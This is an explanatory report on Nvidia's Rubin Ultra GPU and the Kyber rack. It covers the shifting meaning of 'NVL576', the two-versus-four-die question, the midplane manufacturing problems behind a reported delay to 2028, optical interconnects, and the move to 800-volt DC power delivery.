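# NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the 600-kilowatt Kyber rack

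## What did Nvidia announce, and what does "NVL576" mean now?

Rubin Ultra is a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia is developing for data centers that train and run AI models. Nvidia first described it in March 2025 and set its release for the second half of 2027. NVL576 is Nvidia's name for the largest computer it plans to build from Rubin Ultra, but the machine it refers to has changed. In March 2025, it meant a single cabinet, the Kyber rack, holding 144 GPUs with four large chips in each, or 576 chips. Since March 2026, it has meant eight cabinets of an older design with 72 GPUs in each, or 576 GPUs.

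This report calls the first machine the 2025 NVL576 and the second the 2026 NVL576. The 600-kilowatt figure that made the name widely known is for the single-cabinet 2025 NVL576, not the eight-cabinet 2026 NVL576.

### Dies, packages and racks

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at a time, through a mask called a reticle, so a "reticle-sized" die is about as large as a die can be. Rubin Ultra's reticle-sized dies are 800 square millimeters each, according to *Kyber Rack*, a March 2026 report by the German technology site Heise. To make a processor larger than one die, a manufacturer mounts several side by side in a package, the unit that fits one socket on a circuit board. "GPU" properly means the whole package, however many dies it holds, but Nvidia has not always used the word that way.

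Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies in the package. Each stack is a pile of memory chips connected to the processor by very short wires. Nvidia plans to use a generation called HBM4E in Rubin Ultra.

A rack is the cabinet that holds the packages, their power supplies and their switches. Nvidia's NVLink connections join the GPUs inside it so closely that they work almost as one machine. These GPUs form an NVLink domain, and the number after "NVL" in a product name gives the domain's size. The size matters because data moves much more slowly once it leaves the domain. In the 2025 NVL576, the NVLink connections were to carry 1.5 petabytes a second, about 13 times the 115 terabytes a second planned for the network cards leading out of the rack.

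Nvidia began selling such racks with its Blackwell GPUs, starting with the GB200 NVL72 in 2024. The GB300 NVL72 followed in 2025 with an improved chip called Blackwell Ultra. In March 2026 Nvidia said the next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, was in full production and due to ship in the second half of that year. Vera is the general-purpose processor, or CPU, that accompanies the Rubin GPU. An ordinary Rubin package has two reticle-sized dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. All these systems use a rack called Oberon, which holds 72 packages in horizontal trays. Rubin Ultra is a stronger version of the Rubin architecture, as Blackwell Ultra was of Blackwell. The next architecture, Feynman, is due in 2028, according to the schedule Nvidia's chief executive gave in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*.

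### The specification of March 2025

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the 2025 NVL576 at the company's GTC conference, and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported the figures. Each Rubin Ultra package would hold four reticle-sized dies and 1 terabyte of HBM4E. It would perform 100 petaflops in FP4, or 100 million billion operations a second on four-bit numbers. AI models work well with such coarse numbers when answering queries. For the whole rack, Nvidia promised 15 exaflops of FP4 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), 5 exaflops in the more precise FP8 format used for training, 4.6 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 365 terabytes of "fast memory".

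Huang summed up the rack as "600kW, 2.5 million parts, and obviously a whole lot of GPUs". He explained why he was showing it more than two years early: "This transition is going to take years of planning". Data center builders have to arrange land and electricity two to three years ahead. SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that the rack on the show floor was a test vehicle with Blackwell parts and that its architecture was not final.

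Most of Nvidia's figures are consistent. Four dies in each of 144 packages make 576 dies. At 100 petaflops each, 144 packages give 14.4 exaflops, which Nvidia rounded up to 15. The memory bandwidth comes to about 32 terabytes a second for each package.

Patel and colleagues divide the 365 terabytes into 147 terabytes of HBM and 218 terabytes of LPDDR, the slower, cheaper memory attached to the Vera CPUs. The HBM figure matches 144 packages with 1 terabyte each, if a terabyte is 1,024 gigabytes. The LPDDR figure assumes 144 CPUs with about 1.5 terabytes each. Heise gives the 2025 design only 72 CPUs, but Nvidia's 2025 keynote listed 12,672 Vera cores for the system, which makes 144 CPUs at 88 cores each. Heise's number fits the layout Nvidia showed a year later, with two CPUs for every four GPUs. A Kyber rack with half the CPUs would have about 109 terabytes less LPDDR, unless each CPU carried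 more of it, so the 365-terabyte total for the 2025 design may not hold for its successor.

Nvidia also claimed a fourteenfold improvement over the GB300 NVL72. Doubling the packages in the rack from 72 to 144 and doubling the dies in each package from two to four each contribute a factor of two, which leaves about 3.5 for faster dies. Half of the promised gain therefore depended on the four-die package, which later had problems.

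### From packages to dies and back again

The number 576 came from a change in how Nvidia counted. With Blackwell it had counted packages, so the GB200 NVL72 is named for its 72 packages, not its 144 dies. In March 2025 Nvidia switched to counting dies. Patel and colleagues called this a new rule of "Jensen math", their name for the company's ways of stating numbers. They had already identified two others. Nvidia often calculates its headline speeds by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation, which doubles the figure (by their account, the 100 petaflops for Rubin Ultra do not rely on this). It also adds together the traffic in both directions when it states a link's bandwidth, so the 1.5 petabytes a second of NVLink probably means 0.75 each way.

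Under the new rule, Nvidia called the first Rubin rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, although it had the same Oberon design and 72 packages as its predecessor. A customer comparing only the names would have thought the NVLink domain had doubled.

Nvidia later went back to counting packages and renamed Vera Rubin NVL144 to Vera Rubin NVL72. Its only explanation was "a branding change", in an editor's note added to an Nvidia blog post about an industry summit in October 2025. The same post still describes Kyber as connecting "576 NVIDIA Rubin Ultra GPUs", which is a count of dies, even though the Rubin rack's new name counts packages.

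Nvidia's return to counting packages also freed the name NVL144, which the company now uses for a Kyber rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages. The Oberon rack that briefly had that name is a different machine.

### The line-up of March 2026

At GTC in March 2026, Nvidia offered Rubin Ultra in three sizes. The smallest, NVL72, is one Oberon rack. Kyber NVL144 is one Kyber rack, which makes it the direct successor to the 2025 NVL576. The name NVL576 now refers to a system of eight Oberon-type racks with 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs each.

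Nvidia calls the network in this eight-rack system "two-layer all-to-all," meaning that any of the 576 GPUs can communicate with any other over NVLink. The links are copper within each rack and optical between racks. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang explained in the keynote that Kyber would connect 144 GPUs with copper, while Oberon would connect 576 by adding optics to a rack that customers already knew. Nvidia had also built a working multirack prototype, called Polyphe, from Blackwell-generation GB200 parts.

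The table gives the numbers behind each name. It has two columns for dies because Rubin Ultra may have two dies per package instead of four, according to the reports below.

| Name | Racks | GPU packages | Dies, at four per package | Dies, at two per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (at first NVL144) | 1 Oberon | 72 | – | 144 |
| 2025 NVL576 | 1 Kyber | 144 | 576 | – |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 1 Oberon | 72 | 288 | 144 |
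| Kyber NVL144 | 1 Kyber | 144 | 576 | 288 |
| 2026 NVL576 | 8 Oberon | 576 | 2,304 | 1,152 |

If each package has four dies, the 2026 NVL576 would be four times the size of the 2025 machine and would be called NVL2304 under the 2025 naming rule.

The name NVL1152 is also ambiguous. In 2025, Patel and colleagues saw signs of a denser Kyber rack, which they called NVL1,152, with 288 packages of four dies each. Nvidia now uses NVL1152 for a planned Feynman system of eight Kyber racks with 144 packages each.

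Nvidia called the 2026 NVL576 the "flagship" of the three options, but Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, a review of the conference published a week later, expected low volumes for testing. They also listed an NVL288, two Kyber racks joined by copper, which Nvidia had not named among the three. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028 and that the eight-rack system might also be late.

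### Two dies or four?

The number of dies in a Rubin Ultra package is the least certain part of the specification, and most of the performance figures depend on it.

Coverage of the March 2026 conference still described the original chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* gave it four compute chiplets (another word for dies) and a terabyte of HBM4E, and Heise gave it four dies and 16 stacks of memory. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because covers hide the places where the GPUs would sit in Heise's photograph, and Heise presumed that no finished samples existed. The board could show how many packages Nvidia meant to mount on it, but not what would be inside them. Huang said that the chip was "taping out", the step at which a designer sends the finished layout to the factory, but he gave no number of dies in that passage.

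Two weeks later, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that factory planning centered on a package with two dies. According to its report, as summarized in TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), a four-die package would cover 7.5 to 8 times the area of a reticle, seriously affecting cost and yield, the share of finished units that work. Wccftech, a hardware news site, added that heat and stress could warp such a large package.

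These difficulties were apparent from the start. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated the required area at almost eight reticles. They expected Nvidia to split the package across two interposers, the layers that wire neighboring dies together, and to mount both on a base larger than the industry's standard limit of 120 millimeters a side.

Wccftech also passed on a claim that the change would not reduce performance, because Nvidia would restore the missing dies on the circuit board, in a "2+2" arrangement. This would restore the die count of each compute blade, the board that slides into a Kyber rack, but not of the whole rack. The 2025 blade had eight dies, in two packages of four. The blade shown in 2026 has four packages, so with two dies in each it also has eight. But the number of blades in a rack has fallen from 72 to 36, according to Patel and colleagues. The rack still holds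 144 packages, so with two-die packages it has 288 dies, down from 576 in the 2025 design.

At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported the change as a cancellation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* cites its report that Nvidia dropped the four-die package over "manufacturing execution concerns" and replaced it with one that has two dies and eight stacks of HBM4E. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* says Nvidia scrapped "the more powerful Rubin Ultra chip", which means the four-die chip announced in March 2025, not an additional, faster model. The remaining two-die version has roughly half the performance of the scrapped chip.

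Commercial Times described the factories as staying with two dies, while SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as abandoning four. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia pursued the four-die package for a time while its suppliers planned for the two-die one.

Nvidia's statements in July 2026 did not settle the matter. Asked about that month's reports, a company representative said "Our roadmap is intact" but did not say whether that meant the original roadmap or a revised one (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). Huang's denial a few days later concerned the ordinary Vera Rubin systems (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026), and neither statement gave a number of dies.

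It is safer to assume that Rubin Ultra has two dies per GPU. SemiAnalysis and Commercial Times both report this, and the engineering reason for the change is specific and was predictable a year earlier. The four-die descriptions from March 2026 match the 2025 specification and are based on hardware whose GPUs nobody could see. Still, the reports of a change are unofficial and may share supply-chain sources.

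If they are right, halving the number of dies also halves the performance figures. At 50 petaflops a package, Kyber NVL144 would deliver about 7.2 exaflops of FP4 instead of 14.4, and the 2026 NVL576 about 28.8 instead of 57.6. A Rubin Ultra NVL72 would deliver 3.6 exaflops, the same as Nvidia quotes for the ordinary Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia may find some extra speed in the design, as Tom's Hardware expects, but a Rubin Ultra package would no longer be twice as fast as an ordinary Rubin package.

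Better memory could still set the new chip apart, but that is now in doubt too. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (August 2026) reported that Nvidia had originally planned to use HBM4E in 12-layer stacks, but was considering alternatives because memory chips were in short supply and it was unclear when suppliers' HBM4E would pass testing. The alternatives were HBM4E with 8 layers, or the older HBM4 with 12 or 8, and Nvidia had not yet chosen.

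The terabyte announced in 2025 needed 16 stacks, each with 16 layers of 4 gigabytes. A rough calculation for the four options assumes eight stacks per package, with 4 gigabytes in each layer of HBM4E and 3 in each layer of HBM4, the densities that Patel and colleagues gave for Rubin Ultra and Rubin. Twelve layers would then provide 384 gigabytes with HBM4E or 288 with HBM4, and eight layers would provide 256 or 192. An ordinary Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so only the 12-layer HBM4E would give Rubin Ultra more memory, and two of the options would give it less.

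## Why pack 144 GPUs into one rack, and can it be built by 2027?

Kyber is dense because copper wires work only over short distances. The GPUs in an NVLink domain constantly exchange data, either as electrical signals through copper or as light through optical fiber. Optical links cost more and use more power than copper because they need a device at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. But copper weakens fast signals, and at NVLink's speeds a plain wire can carry them only a meter or two. To fit more GPUs into a copper domain, designers have to put them closer together.

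Patel and colleagues describe Nvidia's approach as "copper where they can, and optics where they must". They see the same reasoning in another 2026 product, a rack of 256 Vera CPUs packed so tightly that it needs liquid cooling. They say the savings on optical parts exceed the cost of the extra cooling. Nvidia also calls its copper connections power-efficient, but doesn't say how much power they save.

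### From the blades to the switches

The compute blades stand upright at the front of a Kyber rack. In the version Nvidia showed in March 2026, they sit in two chassis, with 18 blades in each. Each blade has four GPUs and two Vera CPUs, so the rack holds 36 × 4 = 144 GPUs and 72 CPUs. The 2025 prototype had four chassis of 18 blades, with two GPUs on each blade.

The blades in each chassis plug into a midplane, a large circuit board behind the chassis. Twelve switch blades sit behind the two midplanes and hold six NVLink switches each, or 72 in all. An NVLink switch is a chip that passes data from one GPU to another. Each switch blade plugs into both midplanes, so a GPU in one chassis can send data to a GPU in the other.

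Patel and colleagues give the speeds of these parts. Each GPU has 72 lanes that carry 200 gigabits a second in each direction, for a total of 14.4 terabits a second each way. Each switch has 144 such lanes, for a total of 28.8 terabits. The two sides match exactly:

144 GPUs × 14.4 Tbit/s = 2,073.6 Tbit/s

72 switches × 28.8 Tbit/s = 2,073.6 Tbit/s

The switches can therefore handle every GPU sending at full speed at once. The lane counts also imply that each GPU has one lane to each of the 72 switches, so data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs.

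This layout leaves no port for a 145th GPU. To build the NVL288, which joins two Kyber racks with copper, Nvidia would need switches with twice as many ports or would have to accept less bandwidth between GPUs. Patel and colleagues believed the next switch would have the extra ports, although all their evidence from suppliers pointed to the same bandwidth as before.

Nvidia usually adds both directions together, which turns 14.4 terabits a second each way into 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU. It quotes the same figure for an ordinary Rubin GPU in an Oberon rack. A whole Kyber rack would reach about 518 terabytes a second, twice Oberon's 260 but only about a third of the 1.5 petabytes Nvidia promised for the design it announced in March 2025. On these figures, Kyber's advantage over Oberon is that twice as many GPUs can communicate at full speed. The final numbers may differ, because Patel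 and colleagues took theirs from prototypes for the ordinary Rubin generation and expected Nvidia to redo the design for Rubin Ultra.

### The midplane

In an Oberon rack, cables at the back connect the GPUs to the switches. The Vera Rubin NVL72 uses 5,000 copper cables, totaling more than two miles, bundled into four cartridges that Nvidia assembles and tests in advance. Kyber replaces the cables with traces, thin copper lines inside the midplane board, which carry every NVLink connection in the rack.

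Tom's Hardware says a Kyber rack wired with cables would need more than 20,000 of them. That seems about double the right number. An Oberon rack has 72 GPUs with 72 lanes each, so it needs 5,184 cables, which fits Nvidia's figure of 5,000. The same calculation for 144 GPUs gives 10,368. The higher number would be right if each direction needed its own pair of wires, but Patel and colleagues describe lanes that carry both directions on one pair. Even 10,000 cables would be hard to fit in one cabinet, and someone would have to install each one, and any of them could fail.

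Kyber still uses some cables. The distances inside a switch blade are too long for circuit-board traces, so short "flyover" cables carry signals above the board from each switch to the connectors at the blade's edge. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia has told suppliers to prepare to attach these cables directly to the switch's package, which would preserve more of the signal.

The midplane is an extreme example of a circuit board, which is a stack of insulating sheets with copper traces between them. Tom's Hardware cites unnamed trade analyses that describe a 78-layer board of nearly a square meter, made by pressing together three sections of 26 layers each. The gaps between traces are 25 micrometers or less, about a third of the width of a human hair. The traces' impedance, or opposition to a fast-changing signal, has to stay within 5% of its target because part of the signal bounces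 back wherever the impedance changes. 龙's article *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the board combines a top-grade copper laminate with quartz cloth and PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon.

Each of these requirements makes the others harder to meet. More layers mean deeper holes to connect them, and deep holes distort fast signals. A larger board has more places for a defect. A factory can discard a faulty cable cartridge and keep the other three, but one bad trace buried in the midplane could spoil the whole board. The dimensions come from unnamed analysts and may not match the board Nvidia finally orders, but any similar board would be difficult to make in large numbers.

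### The reported delay

On July 5, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported in a series of posts on X that Kyber NVL144 had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. It blamed the midplane, which "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint", as quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. SemiAnalysis described a problem with making the board itself, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that the firm had not mentioned defective chips or trouble with any part mounted on the board.

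A delay of more than a year from the planned date would push Kyber to the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Feynman is also due in 2028, so Rubin Ultra might be the newest GPU in a Kyber rack for only a short time.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had tried and abandoned a substitute, the NVL72x2, which placed two Oberon racks back to back and joined them with copper. This would have linked 144 GPUs without a midplane. Large cloud companies rejected it for its "odd design and heavy operational burden", according to SemiAnalysis posts quoted by The Next Web. SemiAnalysis did not detail the objections, but Tom's Hardware suggested that these could include repairs, cooling, cabling and the layout of the data center.

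The 2026 NVL576 was likely to ship late too, or in small numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis concluded that Nvidia had "no proven solution" for linking more Rubin Ultra GPUs over NVLink than one Oberon rack holds. If that is right, the largest Rubin Ultra domain that customers can buy in quantity in 2027 will have 72 GPUs, the same as the GB200 NVL72 of 2024. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to make up for the missing Kyber racks by selling many more Oberon racks, according to 龙.

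Nvidia's reply, "Our roadmap is intact", did not mention Kyber or a date. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, treated it as a denial of the delay. Tom's Hardware took it to mean only that Nvidia would still offer the products on its roadmap, though not necessarily on the dates it had announced. The narrower reading is better, because a company that has moved a product from 2027 to 2028 can still truthfully say that its roadmap is intact.

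Suppliers in Taiwan told the trade newspaper Digitimes that a Kyber delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its dominance of the market or the supply chains for servers (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). Their view makes sense if Nvidia can put the same GPUs into Oberon racks, but it is not evidence that Kyber is on time.

Nvidia's announcements in the autumn did not settle the question either. In October, at the Open Compute Project summit, where companies share hardware designs, Nvidia contributed designs for its Vera Rubin racks and compute trays, which belong to the generation already in production (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). Colette Kress, the finance chief, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, said in a statement with the quarterly results on November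 17, "Vera Rubin is off to an explosive start, our roadmap is on track".

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) described the roadmap as set, with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Nvidia could keep to that schedule without shipping any Kyber racks in 2027, because it also plans to sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks. Customers also already know Oberon. Kerravala reported that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell, the first generation to use the rack. Their experience with Oberon probably helped, and it would help less with Kyber.

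The evidence for a delay comes from a single source, a series of posts by SemiAnalysis that the news coverage repeats. But SemiAnalysis named a specific part that would be hard to make by any account, and a specific substitute that customers had turned down. Nvidia has responded only with general statements about its roadmap, though saying that Kyber would ship in 2027 would have settled the question. Rubin Ultra will most likely arrive in Oberon racks in 2027, with Kyber following in 2028.

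### Joining racks with light

Optical links would let Nvidia build a larger domain without a denser rack, which is the idea behind the 2026 NVL576. Its 576 GPUs are four times as many as one switch has ports for, so a single layer of switches cannot connect them all directly, and Nvidia adds a second layer. GPUs in the same rack exchange data over copper alone. Data bound for another rack goes over copper to a switch in its own rack, over an optical link to a second-layer switch, over another optical link to a switch in the destination rack, and then over copper to the GPU.

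Nvidia has shown with its Polyphe prototype that this can work. But Patel and colleagues report that Polyphe uses pluggable optics, separate modules that slot into the front of a switch. They had earlier studied a 576-GPU system of this kind and found that the cost of the modules made it uneconomical.

By a rough calculation, each rack would need 648 modules of 1.6 terabits a second if every Rubin Ultra GPU could send its full 14.4 terabits a second to other racks. The second layer of switches would need the same number again for the far ends of the links. Eight racks would therefore require 10,368 modules, or 18 for each GPU. Nvidia could use fewer if it accepted slower connections between racks than within them.

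Co-packaged optics should make such a system cheaper to run. The parts that convert signals to light sit inside the switch's package, so the electrical signal travels only a tiny distance and no separate modules are needed. Nvidia already offers co-packaged optics in its Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches, which connect racks over an ordinary data center network. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis does not expect NVLink switches with co-packaged optics to be ready for full production before the Feynman generation. Patel and colleagues therefore expect Nvidia to build the 2026 NVL576 only in small numbers for testing, and to use optics between racks in volume only with Feynman's NVL1152.

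In theory, the same optical switches could also replace Kyber's midplane by linking smaller groups of GPUs into a domain of 144. Tom's Hardware raised this possibility but could not say whether the optical links would match Kyber's bandwidth and delay, or whether they would be ready for large orders. If the switches are not ready for the NVL576, they are unlikely to be ready to replace the midplane.

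Google reaches much larger domains with its own AI chips, called TPUs. Tom's Hardware gives about 1,024 to 1,152 chips for the TPU 8i and up to 9,600 for the TPU 8t, compared with 256 for a system that AMD is planning. Google has long built its large TPU systems as a grid, in which each chip connects directly to a few neighbors and passes along data meant for chips farther away. Copper connects neighbors in the same rack, and optical links connect the racks. No chip needs a short wire to every switch, so Google has less reason to pack its chips closely together. But data may pass through many chips on the way, whereas in Kyber it passes through one switch. How a grid of 9,600 TPUs compares with a Kyber rack of 144 GPUs therefore depends on how often distant chips need to exchange data, as well as on the number of chips.

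## How can one rack be fed 600 kilowatts and kept cool?

*Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (Walton, 2025) puts the Kyber rack's power at up to 600 kilowatts, five times the 120 kilowatts of a Blackwell rack. Most of the increase came from quadrupling the number of dies, from 144 to 576. Power per die rose by only about a quarter, from 0.83 to 1.04 kilowatts, including each die's share of the memory, CPUs, switches and losses.

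### How much power does Kyber need now?

Nvidia did not repeat the 600-kilowatt figure when it showed the redesigned Kyber rack in March 2026. If the rack uses two-die packages, as reported, its 288 dies would need 300 kilowatts at the 2025 rate of 1.04 kilowatts per die.

That is probably too low, because Nvidia has since raised the power of each GPU. An ordinary Rubin package can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*. At that setting, 144 packages alone would draw 331 kilowatts. Nvidia also offers a more efficient 1,800-watt setting, at which they would draw 259 kilowatts.

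The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a better guide, since it has half as many two-die packages, CPUs and NVLink switches as Kyber. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) puts its power at about 225 kilowatts, and SemiAnalysis's *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026) gives 180 to 220. Most of this goes to the rack's 36 processor boards, which each hold two GPUs and a CPU and can use up to 4,800 watts, or 173 kilowatts in total. The switches, network cards, storage and conversion losses account for the rest. Doubling the rack's total power gives 360 to 450 kilowatts for a Kyber with two-die packages.

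Analysts have published higher estimates. TrendForce expected about 660 kilowatts for a Rubin Ultra rack, and Bontigui and colleagues wrote of Kyber "approaching 660kW". Both wrote before SemiAnalysis reported, at the end of June, that Nvidia had canceled the four-die package. Spread over 144 packages, 660 kilowatts is 4.6 kilowatts each, about one and a half times the Vera Rubin figure. Nvidia's planned power cabinet can also supply exactly 660 kilowatts, so the estimates may reflect the cabinet's capacity more than the rack's needs. Kyber could well draw around 450 kilowatts while its suppliers design for 600 or more. At 450 kilowatts, it would need three-quarters of the current and coolant of a 600-kilowatt rack.

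### Why 54 volts is not enough

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current:

600,000 W ÷ 54 V ≈ 11,100 A

600,000 W ÷ 800 V = 750 A

The heat lost in a conductor equals its resistance times the square of the current. Going from 54 to 800 volts cuts the current by a factor of about 15, which cuts the heat in the same piece of copper by a factor of about 220. Engineers give up much of that saving to use thinner, lighter conductors.

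The racks now in production are already close to the limit at 54 volts. Nvidia cools their busbars, the copper bars that carry power to the trays, with liquid so that they can handle up to 5,000 amps. At 54 volts, that is 270 kilowatts, enough for a Vera Rubin rack but not for Kyber, even at the low end of the estimate above.

The power supplies would also take up too much room. Nvidia calculates that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar and 64 rack units of power shelves, a stack 2.8 meters high. At the same ratio, a 600-kilowatt rack would need about 38 units of shelves, which would fill most of an ordinary cabinet.

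### From the grid to the chip

In most data centers today, a transformer lowers the incoming supply, often 13,800 volts of alternating current (AC), to 415 or 480 volts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which converts it to direct current (DC) so that a battery can be connected, then back to AC. Overhead conductors called busways carry it to the racks. Power shelves in each rack convert it to DC at about 54 volts, and converters on the boards lower it to 12 volts and then to the roughly 1 volt the chips use.

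Nvidia wants to convert the power to 800 volts DC once, at the edge of the building, and carry it at that voltage to the rack. In Kyber, a module on each blade would lower it to about 50 volts, and the last conversion steps would stay much the same. But converting directly from 13,800 volts needs semiconductors that barely exist as commercial products, according to Bontigui and colleagues. They expect operators to keep the ordinary transformer at first and convert from 415 volts. They expect solid-state transformers, which replace the transformer and the converter with a single electronic device, to follow in large numbers from 2029.

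Until then, a sidecar next to the rack can do the conversion, so the building can keep its AC wiring. The sidecar takes in 415-volt AC and sends 800-volt DC through cables to the compute rack. One model on display at Nvidia's March 2026 conference had seven 110-kilowatt shelves, six to supply 660 kilowatts and one as a spare. Data Center Dynamics (DCD) pointed out that the sidecar Nvidia showed in 2025, which also handled cooling, was as large as the rack itself, so a 600-kilowatt rack took up the floor space of two. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a power cabinet will cost $400,000 to $500,000, about ten times as much as the AC equipment it replaces.

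They also estimate how much of the incoming power reaches the chips at each stage of the change:

| Arrangement | Expected period | Power reaching the chips |
|---|---|---|
| AC to the rack, about 54 V inside | Today | 82.0% |
| Sidecar feeding an Oberon rack | 2026–2027 | 83.7% |
| Sidecar feeding Kyber, no central UPS | 2027–2028 | 86.5% |
| 800 V DC throughout the building | Late 2028–2029 | 86.9% |
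| Solid-state transformers | After 2029 | 87.4% |

The total gain is 5.4 percentage points, close to the "up to 5%" Nvidia claims. About half of it comes in the third row, mainly from removing the central UPS. Google and Meta removed theirs years ago and put batteries in their AC racks instead, so operators can get much of this gain without 800 volts.

Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026) cites a much larger estimate, from a model by the research firm Enverus in which the share of power reaching the processors rises by 14 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because every arrangement needs a final converter beside the chip, and that converter is only 92% efficient by Bontigui and colleagues' figures. The Enverus model must either leave out this step or assume a much better converter.

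Nvidia's claims about copper also vary. It first said that 800-volt DC could carry 85% more power than 415-volt AC through the same conductor, and in October 2025 it said "over 150% more". The advantage depends on which wires one counts. At equal current, a three-phase AC line delivers about 240 watts per amp for each of its three wires, while an 800-volt DC line delivers 400 watts per amp for each of its two, which is 67% more. If the AC line has a fourth, neutral wire, the advantage grows to about 120%.

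### The hazards of 800 volts

When a switch opens under load, the current can jump across the gap as an arc of hot plasma. Alternating current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which puts the arc out, but direct current doesn't, so the arc can keep burning. Solar plants and ships already use breakers that interrupt DC at these voltages, and ABB is adapting a solid-state breaker for data centers. Solid-state breakers stop the current in microseconds and have no moving contacts for an arc to form between.

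The higher voltage also makes maintenance harder. A technician can swap a tray on a 48-volt system with little protection, but at 800 volts many of the same jobs would probably require a qualified person wearing a face shield, insulated gloves and clothing that can withstand an electric arc. Switching off the supply does not make the rack safe at once, because its capacitors and batteries stay charged.

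Electrical codes do not yet fully cover 800-volt DC. The US National Electrical Code is due to do so in its 2029 edition, but Bontigui and colleagues expect only the basics by then and complete rules in 2032 or 2035. Until then, builders have to get approval site by site, which is easier for the largest cloud companies than for smaller ones. Engineers also disagree about whether to ground one of the conductors. If neither is grounded, both need full protection and every branch needs a monitor for damaged insulation. Grounding one requires fewer protective devices but removes the electrical isolation between converters. Nvidia lists fault detection and protection against excess current as areas that still need innovation.

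Google, Meta and Microsoft have written a specification, Diablo 400, that uses one conductor at +400 volts, one at −400 and a grounded midpoint between them. The equipment still receives 800 volts, but no conductor is more than 400 volts from ground, so manufacturers can use parts already in mass production for electric cars. The drawback is that this layout needs a third conductor along the whole route and connectors that join and separate the three in the right order. Diablo 400 also allows the two-wire 800-volt layout that Nvidia prefers.

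### When will 800 volts arrive?

Nvidia originally planned for 800-volt data centers to enter full-scale production alongside Kyber in 2027. On June 9, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that large shipments of the two-wire design would slip to 2028 or later. Longport, an investor site, describes the report as a note to institutional clients, so the public knows it through secondhand accounts, which differ slightly on the date. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*, says "beyond 2028", while DIGITIMES's *800VDC傳延遲至2028年* (2026) describes a one-year delay, which would mean 2028. DIGITIMES added that suppliers had received no formal notice from Nvidia. According to Longport's account, cloud companies see too little gain in efficiency to justify the added complexity, and prefer existing low-voltage systems or 400 volts.

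Morgan Stanley disagreed the next day. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank checked with suppliers and found that the power cabinets were on schedule and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Delta was due to ship the first ones to a large North American cloud company in the fourth quarter of 2026. It also found that cloud companies were moving their development work from ±400 volts to 800 volts, the opposite of what SemiAnalysis reported.

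The two accounts are compatible on timing. A first delivery in 2026 is little guide to when large volumes will follow, and Morgan Stanley itself expected small quantities at first. In July, Chen reported that production would begin in the first quarter of 2027 and that Delta would increase its output in the second. In August, Nvidia still promised a power cabinet for existing AC buildings in the second half of 2026, in *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* (2026). Tarre (2026), in *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories*, describes this as the middle stage of a path from AC buildings to fully 800-volt ones.

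Kyber largely determines when demand for 800-volt equipment will grow, because it cannot run without 800 volts. An Oberon rack can use 800 volts but does not need it, and TrendForce lists the power cabinet as an option for Vera Rubin. If Kyber slips to 2028, most of the demand slips too, which fits TrendForce's forecast of widespread use in 2028.

### When thousands of GPUs work in step

Rapid swings in power demand are another problem when training a large AI model. Each GPU works on its part of a calculation, then exchanges results with the others before starting the next step. The GPUs draw more power while calculating than while waiting. Because they do this in step, the whole building's demand can jump within a fraction of a second, which strains generators, transformers and the grid. In an ordinary data center, thousands of unrelated jobs draw the most power at different times, so their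 swings roughly cancel out.

Operators have traditionally handled peaks by building more supply than they normally need. Charlie Boyle, who heads Nvidia's DGX systems, told DCD that many customers provide 1.3 to 1.5 times the rack's power. For a 600-kilowatt rack, that would mean 780 to 900 kilowatts, and up to a third of that capacity would usually sit idle.

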